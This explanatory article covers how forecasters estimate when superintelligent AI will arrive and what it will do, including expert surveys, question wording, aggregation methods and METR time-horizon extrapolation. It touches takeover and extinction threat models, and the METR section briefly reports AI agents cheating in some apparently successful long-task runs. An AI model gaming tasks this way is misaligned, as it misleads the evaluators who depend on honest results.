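# Forecasting When Superintelligent AI Will Arrive and What It Will Do

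## The two forecasts and the dispute over which is harder

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists as of December 2026. People who plan for one forecast its arrival, which is the date an AI system first meets a stated threshold of capability. They also forecast how reaching that threshold will affect people and institutions, with possible effects ranging from faster economic growth to human extinction. Forecasters, including some of the best-known writers on the subject, disagree about which forecast is harder to get right.

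The idea dates from the early decades of computing. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, quoted in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses "superintelligence" in much the same sense, to mean intelligence far above human levels.

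Many forecasts use a lower threshold than superintelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses the term for a machine capable of "human-comparable cognitive performance". Someone can consistently expect AGI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2045. A date is of little use until the forecaster states the threshold, because two people who both expect "AI by 2035" may mean quite different things.

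Forecasts of superintelligence's consequences need the same care, because misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) is only one possibility. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists others, including a takeover by the humans who control superintelligence, new weapons, and unsettled questions about the rights of digital beings.

### Forecasts as probabilities

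A careful forecast of arrival is a timeline, a probability distribution over dates. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Its 80% interval runs from the date by which arrival has a 10% chance to the date by which it has a 90% chance. *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, describes a survey that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave to 35 participants at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence. It asked for the dates by which human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. The middle answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150.

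The interval spans 122 years, from 2028 to 2150, and is lopsided, with the median of 2050 only 22 years after the 10% date. The median alone omits both the 10% probability of arrival before 2028 and the long tail of later dates. These figures also leave out five respondents who doubted, with varying confidence, that human-level AI would ever come. An individual forecaster with such doubts can assign some probability to "never", so that the probabilities for all dates add up to less than 100%.

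Forecasts of consequences are usually conditional, for example "if superintelligence arrives, there is a 10% chance of human extinction".

Forecasters commonly use the Brier score to grade a probability once the answer is known. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst score. Superforecasters are people with a proven record in scored forecasting tournaments. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI systems did so in July 2025, so the forecast scores (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If no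 AI had succeeded, the 2.3% forecast would have scored about 0.0005.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q.

One bad score proves little, since events with a true probability of 2.3% happen about once in every 43 tries. Over many questions, one can also check a forecaster's calibration. According to an explanation published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, if a well-calibrated forecaster is 90% confident of each of a hundred predictions, about ninety of them come true. A forecaster can get close to calibration by answering 50% to everything, so a useful forecast also has to be precise.

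Scoring a timeline requires breaking it into questions with deadlines. A forecast of a 10% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028 will get a Brier score of 0.01 if none has arrived by then and 0.81 if it has, where lower is better. Most forecasts of what such AI will do can't be scored until it arrives.

### Four kinds of prediction

Armstrong and Sotala sorted predictions about AI into four types, which differ a good deal in when anyone can check them.

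| Type | Example | When a check is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | An AI will pass the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass for human) by 2000 | On the date named |
| Scenarios | If human-level AI turns out to be cheap and simple to duplicate, mass unemployment will follow | Once the condition holds |
| Plans | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce an AI | Once someone carries out the plan |
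| Issues and metastatements | AI is impossible without a new theory of knowledge; AIs in general will show certain dangerous behaviours | For impossibility, whenever someone builds a counterexample; for behaviour, once the systems exist |

Good's 1965 passage contains two of these types of forecast, a timeline and a scenario. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which ended without one. He also claimed that such a machine would set off an intelligence explosion, which can't be tested until the machine exists. Most forecasts of consequences likewise depend on conditions that haven't yet been met. Some may never be checked, since nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of extinction.

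A claim must be put in a form that events could contradict before anyone can check it. Armstrong and Sotala cite a prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, which a reader cannot check without first working out what would count as one. They also discuss the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain statement about itself. From his argument they extract the weaker prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. A prediction extracted this way is usually compatible with more futures than the original claim seemed to allow, and the method is worth trying on any sweeping claim about what superintelligence will do.

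Lack of feedback hurts both forecasts. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) draw on research finding that experts judge poorly when they cannot learn quickly whether they were right. AI forecasters get little such feedback because they are making predictions about a machine that nobody has built. The three suggest tying the large prediction to smaller ones that can be checked sooner.

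They also distinguish achievements that need only grind, the steady application of work and resources, from those that need insight, an idea nobody has had yet. Project managers can often estimate how long grind will take. Insight is harder to predict, and their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had studied heavily but not settled when the three wrote in 2014. In the early 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly guessed that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved first, Fermat's last theorem second and a question about a particular number last. He had the order backwards. The question about the number was settled within a few years and Fermat's last theorem in 1994, while the Riemann hypothesis was still open when MIRI told the story in 2013. The date of superintelligence may be fairly predictable if it needs only more computing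 power, but the forecast interval should be very wide if it needs several insights.

### The case that the date is the hard part

Yudkowsky and Soares separate "hard calls" from "easy calls" and count predicting when dangerous AI will arrive among the hard ones. Their historical example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped warn the United States government about nuclear weapons in 1939. Szilard could see that the technology was possible and would matter enormously, but he could not have predicted that the first weapon would be ready to test in 1945.

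Yudkowsky and Soares count the outcome of superintelligence among the easy calls. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's review of their book, quotes the passage that explains why. Anyone can predict that a given lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn, or that an ice cube will melt in hot water without tracing its molecules. These outcomes are predictable because almost every path leads to them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that almost every path from superintelligence, if it is built with anything like present methods, leads to human extinction, though they regard the means an AI would use as another hard call.

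The letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard helped to write, and Albert Einstein signed, supports the view that nobody could name the year, but gives less support to the view that consequences are easy to predict. Einstein and Szilard (1939) called it "almost certain" that physicists could achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium "in the immediate future", and Enrico Fermi's group did so in December 1942. Einstein and Szilard thought bombs were conceivable but "much less certain", and perhaps too heavy to carry by air. American aircraft dropped two in August 1945. They were thus more confident about the physics, which they dated only loosely, than about the weapon that would follow from it.

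Quirk accepts two of the book's easy calls, that artificial minds will eventually far exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. Quirk is less persuaded that it would choose to do so, or that it would refuse to serve its makers. Quirk also objects that the comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that easy calls can fail, citing Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

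People who otherwise agree on a lot disagree about the analogy. Physics explains why an ice cube melts from nearly any arrangement of its molecules, and arithmetic gives the odds of winning a lottery. For superintelligence, the claim that nearly all paths lead to the same outcome rests on an argument about the goals and abilities such systems would have, so the forecast can be no stronger than that argument.

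### The case that the outcome is the hard part

In his 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted when greater-than-human intelligence would be created: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He based this forecast, which still has four years to run, largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

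Vinge was far less confident about what would come afterwards. The essay describes science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future", and calls the event a singularity because existing models would stop working there. Vinge distinguished a mind that thinks faster than a human from one that is better in kind. A dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight, and humans might compare to a strong superintelligence in the same way. Yudkowsky (2007) restated the strongest version of this view, that knowing what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least that smart.

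Vinge's own view was somewhat weaker. The same essay discusses possible human extinction and calls it "pretty bad". In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected criticisms of the idea and argued that minds capable of abstract thought could understand greater minds at least in general terms. Vinge admitted having no decisive answer and defended a milder claim, that progress under superintelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Vinge still found the strong claim intuitively appealing, but kept speculating about what superhuman minds would be like and thought such speculation would be a matter of life and death if the transition were gradual.

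Vinge was not certain about arrival either. In a 1998 message to the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, he ranked the most likely futures. The second was that no singularity would happen, because engineers would never learn to manage very complex software. His contrast with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore one of degree of confidence. All three expected superintelligence to be possible, but they differ over whether when it will arrive or what it will do can be predicted more firmly.

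### How finely one asks

A third answer is that neither forecast is harder in general, and that the difficulty depends on how much detail one wants. Hal Finney argued this on the same email list, using the comparison of humans to insects. A butterfly doesn't understand human society, but it behaves as though large animals are a possible threat, and its crude model of humans works at that level of detail. People might likewise foresee some simple facts about a superintelligence without understanding its thoughts.

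Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof that no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. Anyone who could do so could also make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof covers only exact and consistent prediction. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance and that people can often foresee an overall outcome without foreseeing the steps that lead to it. Replying to Vinge in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about outcomes with the example of a strong chess program, whose victory is easier to predict than its moves.

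Similarly, a forecast of when AI will arrive can rule out many timelines without coming close to naming a year. In 2013 MIRI thought nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away.

This answer explains only part of the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares pair a precise question about dates (exactly when will superintelligence arrive?) with a coarse one about outcomes (will humanity survive?), while Vinge paired a 25-year window for its arrival with the whole character of the world afterward. But a coarse question can still be hard to answer. A coin toss is hard to predict even though it has only two possible outcomes, and informed people still disagree about the yes-or-no question of whether humanity would survive superintelligence.

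### Why the difference matters for decisions

Suppose two people each put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. One thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by then and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon afterwards if it does. The other thinks it has a 10% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Both pairs of estimates multiply to 5%, but they justify different plans.

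Someone who expects AI to arrive early has reason to favour safety research that produces results within a few years. Someone who expects it later has time for slower work on fundamentals, and should care more about whether that work will succeed when it is needed. In deciding whether to delay AI, the arrival date determines how much research can happen without a delay, and the consequences determine how much harm an extra year of research might prevent. If people disagree enough about the date, that alone can determine whether they think the problem is worth working on now. In a 2009 conversation that MIRI describes, Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. On Aaronson's estimate at the time, there was little reason to work on the problem yet. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that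 because AI's arrival is hard to date, people must act without a date, since they could wait for a reliable one until it was too late.

Rivals complicate this further, because their behaviour depends on their own two forecasts. Vinge argued in 1993 that a ban would fail even if every government feared superintelligence, since the advantages of automation are so great that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Five years later Vinge imagined two states in an arms race, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good, and each taking larger chances as they neared the finish. They hurry because they believe superintelligence is near, but the risk looks worth taking because they also believe the winner will keep control. A state that expected even the winner to lose control would have much less reason to race.

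## Asking experts for a date, and how the wording moves it

The most direct way to forecast when superintelligence will arrive is to ask people who know about AI or forecasting. Most surveys ask when human-level AI will arrive, and some then ask how long it will take to get from there to superintelligence. Small differences in wording can change the answers by decades.

### Writing a question that events can settle

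The first principle in the *FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, is that everyone should understand beforehand which outcomes will count. For a question about AI, that means stating how capable the system must be, what it may cost to run, who decides whether it qualifies, and whether forecasters should allow for a deliberate slowdown.

Vague thresholds make survey questions hard to interpret. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked 170 people in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most existing professions or the professions that most people work in. An AI that could do only office, shop and driving jobs might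 come close to the threshold on the second reading but fall far short on the first.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses a tighter definition. Machines must collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks come from O*NET, a public database of occupations. Fixing the comparison at 2019 keeps the human standard from rising as workers get better tools. The word "collectively" lets a thousand specialised programs count together, whereas another question might require a single general system.

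Müller and Bostrom set no cost limit, so a system that spent a million dollars on an afternoon's bookkeeping would still count as matching a human bookkeeper. Some later surveys require machines to be cheaper than human workers, while others let them cost several times as much. A system could meet the looser condition well before the stricter one.

Müller and Bostrom also told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the answers leave out the chance of such a disruption. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2050 if nothing disrupts science, and a disruption that would delay it past 2050 has a 20% chance of happening. They would answer 60% on the survey, but their overall probability is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. It's also unclear whether a treaty to slow AI down would count as a "negative" disruption, especially to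 a respondent who would welcome one. Anyone using the date to decide whether to support a slowdown needs a question that explicitly tells respondents to assume there won't be one.

### The expert panel of 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers LEAP collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The definition excludes manual work but is still demanding,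 because falling short in a single office occupation would delay the date of AGI.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise such a system before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it is not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

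The question also asks whether more than half the panellists will agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as whether it will exist. This gives the question a judge, so it can have an answer even if the definition turns out to be hard to apply. But respondents now have to forecast the judges too:

P(panel agrees) = P(AGI) × P(agrees if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(agrees if no AGI)

Someone who thinks AGI has a 70% chance of existing by 2100, and that the panel would recognise it 95% of the time if it exists and wrongly announce it 30% of the time if it doesn't, should answer about 76%. The date also changes, because it becomes the date when a majority of the panel agrees, which could be years after the system arrives, or before it if the panel is easily impressed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project, so anyone who answers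 "2050" is imagining the verdict of a panel that may no longer be meeting by then.

The institute itself has made a mistake with this kind of wording. In 2025 it asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the scenario that best matched events. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers objected. That was wrong because a forecaster who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" can give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will and a 77% chance that nobody will.

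Even the 2026 report contains two thresholds. A footnote describes the AGI question as asking when a commercial system will outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, and the footnote mentions no cost limit.

### "Every task" and "every occupation"

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that a change in wording shifted forecasts by almost seventy years. In October 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another asked the same about every occupation. Both instructed respondents to consider whether this would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

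The combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For every occupation, the 10% date was 2037 and the 50% date was 2116. Yet an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 2016 and 2022 waves of the survey also had gaps of more than sixty years between the 50% dates for tasks and occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers in the 2016 wave put the 50% date for full automation of labour 122 years away.

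Grace and colleagues don't know why this happens. Only the task question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, but that probably doesn't explain much of the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers from respondents who were asked for a probability for a given year. Their median was 50% for every task within 40 years and 10% for every occupation within 50 years. For disruption alone to explain the drop from 50% to 10%, the typical respondent would have to think such disruption at least 80% likely.

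The occupation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name one of the last jobs that machines would master. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further off than thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add in their preprint that people may think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or may answer about adoption despite the instructions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lends some support to the second suggestion. It describes the occupation forecast as requiring economic deployment, which the question told people to ignore. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, but the human researchers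 who checked it did not correct this misreading.

Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for years or probabilities. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and the rest gave probabilities for fixed years. For the task question, the forecast reached a 50% chance in 17 years with the first format and 34 years with the second. Grace and colleagues had no evidence about which format was more accurate, so they weighted them equally.

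They also estimated the date indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and extending that rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 years for all occupations. This slightly favours the task date, but the method assumes a constant pace and covers only areas where people already work on AI.

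| Question | Threshold | Cost condition | Assumes no major disruption | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | None | Yes | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023, tasks | Every task, better than human workers | Cheaper than humans | Yes | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023, occupations | Every occupation, better than human workers | Cheaper than humans | No | 2116 |
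| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times human cost | None mentioned | 2050, if before 2100 |

The 2023 answers are now mainly of historical interest. The task date had moved from 2060 to 2047 in the fourteen months before that survey, and AI has progressed for three more years since. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that results from a 2024 wave "should be out soon". But in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

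Experts would still disagree even with better definitions. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about dates.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

None of these dates is for superintelligence, which Müller and Bostrom asked about separately. They asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of human-level AI existing, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 75%.

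The 75% depends a lot on who answered. Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median of 90%, while respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors gave 50%. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the most-cited list, while 72, the largest group, came from the AGI conferences. But the result has held up fairly well in a broader sample. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how soon AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions once machines could do every task. The median answers were a 10% chance within 2 years and a 60% chance within 30.

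Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of its arrival. Together, these estimates imply at least a 37.5% chance of superintelligence by 2070, assuming that the time between the two doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives. Adding 30 years to 2040 and keeping the 75% would treat human-level AI by 2040 as certain. Cases in which human-level AI arrives after 2040 and superintelligence follows quickly would add to the 37.5%.

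### Combining the answers

Survey researchers have to combine many individual timelines into one. Averaging the years works badly because very distant dates pull the mean later, and nobody can answer with a date in the past to offset them. Müller and Bostrom's median date for a 50% chance was 2040 and their mean was 2081, even after they excluded everyone who ticked "never". In Adamczewski's data, the median wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years.

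Grace and colleagues average probabilities instead. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, giving a probability Fᵢ(t) that AI has arrived by year t, and then take

F(t) = (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]

The result, called a mixture, is the timeline one would hold after deciding to believe one respondent picked at random. It keeps the minority views, but it can express a belief that no respondent holds. If half the respondents are sure AI will arrive before 2040 and the other half are sure it won't, the mixture gives a 50% chance that it will.

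The median of the probabilities ignores how extreme the outliers are, but it can be unstable when opinion splits into camps. Suppose 51 people say 1% and 49 say 99%. The median is 1% and the mean is about 49%. If two people switch from 1% to 99%, the median jumps to 99% and the mean moves to about 51%. Adamczewski found something like this split in the answers about occupations for the years 2080 and 2100, with one cluster near zero and another near certainty.

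Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), which gives more weight to answers near 0% or 100%. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is about 5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 1%. The lower figure is better only if the person who said 0.1% had good reason to. A single answer of 0% also makes the result zero, or undefined if someone else answered 100%. Adamczewski could not use the method without first altering the data, because so many researchers had answered 0% or 100%.

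Adamczewski prefers to treat tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question, pool them with equal weight and take the median. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The argument for pooling is that readers otherwise pick the number they like. Of seven papers he found that cited either date, six gave only the task date and none gave only the occupation date. But 2073 is far from what either question produced, and reporting it alone hides how much the wording changes the answer, which is what a reader most needs to know.

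Any single curve also combines each person's own uncertainty with the disagreement between people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts to each. In Adamczewski's pooled data, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. The narrow band that Grace and colleagues draw around their curve instead shows how precisely they know the average opinion, and it would shrink with a larger sample even if researchers disagreed just as much.

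### Whose dates to trust

AI researchers know the technology and have watched it improve, but Grace and colleagues warn that they have no special skill at forecasting. Their answers vary so widely that most must be far from the truth, and seemingly trivial changes in wording shift even the averages. Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and 7.6% of those participants had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would come. Enthusiasts are therefore less likely to have dominated the sample, but many of the answers were probably quick guesses.

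Sceptics may also decline to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire and called it biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the missing experts expected later dates, but three answers are too few to show much.

Superforecasters have a track record. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and described forecasting skill as a stable trait, meaning that people who have been accurate tend to stay accurate. It is much less certain that this skill carries over to a question about 2050. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note that skilled forecasters are usually found by scoring them on many questions that resolve soon, which isn't possible when the questions take many years. Superforecasters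 also badly underestimated AI's chance of winning gold at the 2025 mathematical olympiad. In the 2026 panel, their median was within three years of the experts', so the choice of group makes little difference for that question.

Leaders of AI companies, who see models before the public does and decide how much to spend on the next ones, give much earlier dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* contrasts its experts with company leaders who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, describe leaders who expected AGI within one to four years. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since "human-level or superhuman" covers a very wide range. Leaders also benefit from seeming close, because it helps them raise money and hire. They may still be right, but this incentive is a reason to discount a date from someone who won't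 state a threshold and a probability. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Short-term accuracy therefore doesn't yet show which group's timeline to believe.

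## Extending trends to a date

A forecaster can measure how quickly AI is improving and extend the trend until it reaches a target, instead of asking experts for a date. The forecaster still has to judge how much ability would count as superintelligence and whether the recent pace will last, even though the result looks more objective than a survey answer.

### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

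The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers collect software tasks and record or estimate how long each one takes a skilled human. They run an AI on the tasks and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. An AI with a 50% horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human expert five hours, though it may work much faster.

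The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

Even the 12-hour figure was rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had few very long tasks, had often guessed how long humans would need for them, and was running out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. The interval spans more than three and a half doublings, so if horizons double every four months, uncertainty about the present horizon alone amounts to more than a year of progress.

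The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes AI agents completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress is easy to verify. The agents did significantly worse when a task required strategic judgment or anticipating an adversary. They had also cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. A long horizon on coding tasks is therefore weak evidence that an AI could do a whole job.

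Forecasters also disagree about the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress, including METR's horizon. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and tested each curve's predictions against later data. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. On those three, reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. But several upward-bending curves fitted about equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because developers can check answers automatically.

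### Turning a horizon into a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant pace, the time left is

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

In spring 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. If AI could automate the engineering side of AI research once its horizon reached one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon would have to grow about 645-fold, which takes 9.3 doublings. A threshold of three working years would require 10.9 doublings.

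| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 37 months | 65 months |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | 44 months | 76 months |

All four answers start from the same measurement, but they range from spring 2029 to summer 2032. Tripling the target adds 6 to 11 months, while lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven adds 28 to 33 months. If one working month would be enough, a four-month doubling time gives about 23 months, or early 2028.

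The fast and slow doubling times both have some support. *METR Time Horizons* argues that if horizons are doubling every 3.5 months, at least one of three things must be true: the pace will soon slow down, AI could master the benchmarks without becoming AGI, or AGI is on track for the late 2020s. A forecaster cannot use the formula to determine which of these are true.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has used the horizon to date a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much the inputs matter. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo cut his assumed doubling time for the horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three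 years to one. Starting from a horizon of 3.1 hours, the formula gives 60 months with his old inputs and 37 with the new ones.

Kokotajlo's actual median moved less, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because the project's model has more parts than the formula. New measurements supported the faster doubling time, but he lowered the target because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Trend extrapolation is supposed to avoid that kind of personal judgment.

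The doublings may also speed up. If the next one takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one working year in 25 months and three working years in 27. Even an endless series of doublings would take 40 months at that rate, so the choice of target would hardly affect the date. The date depends more on whether the doublings speed up like this than on almost anything METR has measured so far.

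### Coding speedup and revenue

By August 2026 the project wanted measures that depended less on these judgments. One reason, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), was that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The other was that people disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend upwards.

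Their preferred alternative is coding speedup, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. A speedup of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume that what remains grows exponentially:

months to target = doubling time × log₂[(target speedup − 1) ÷ (present speedup − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Reaching the target takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The target matters less here than it does for horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value in the project's full model, adds less than four months.

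However, the present speedup is uncertain. In April 2026 Anthropic's employees reported an average speedup of 4x. A METR study found only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible value. Using it and keeping the other inputs fixed moves the date to spring 2030. The doubling time is uncertain too. Employees' reports had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months after allowing for one unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further because researchers he respected thought growth was slower.

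The project's other new measure is the revenue of the leading AI company. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue the hardest benchmark to game, since customers have to pay for the product. The AI Futures Project relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on that scale. The forecaster then guesses how much revenue a company would have once it had an Automated Coder. This guess is no easier than choosing a horizon, and revenue also depends on how many chips the company uses to serve customers and on its profit margin.

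All three measures gave Kokotajlo similar dates, and Lifland and colleagues took this as a somewhat encouraging sign. It would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each measure. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing, but accept that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Their overall forecasts for the Automated Coder, which assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, still differed a lot:

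| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

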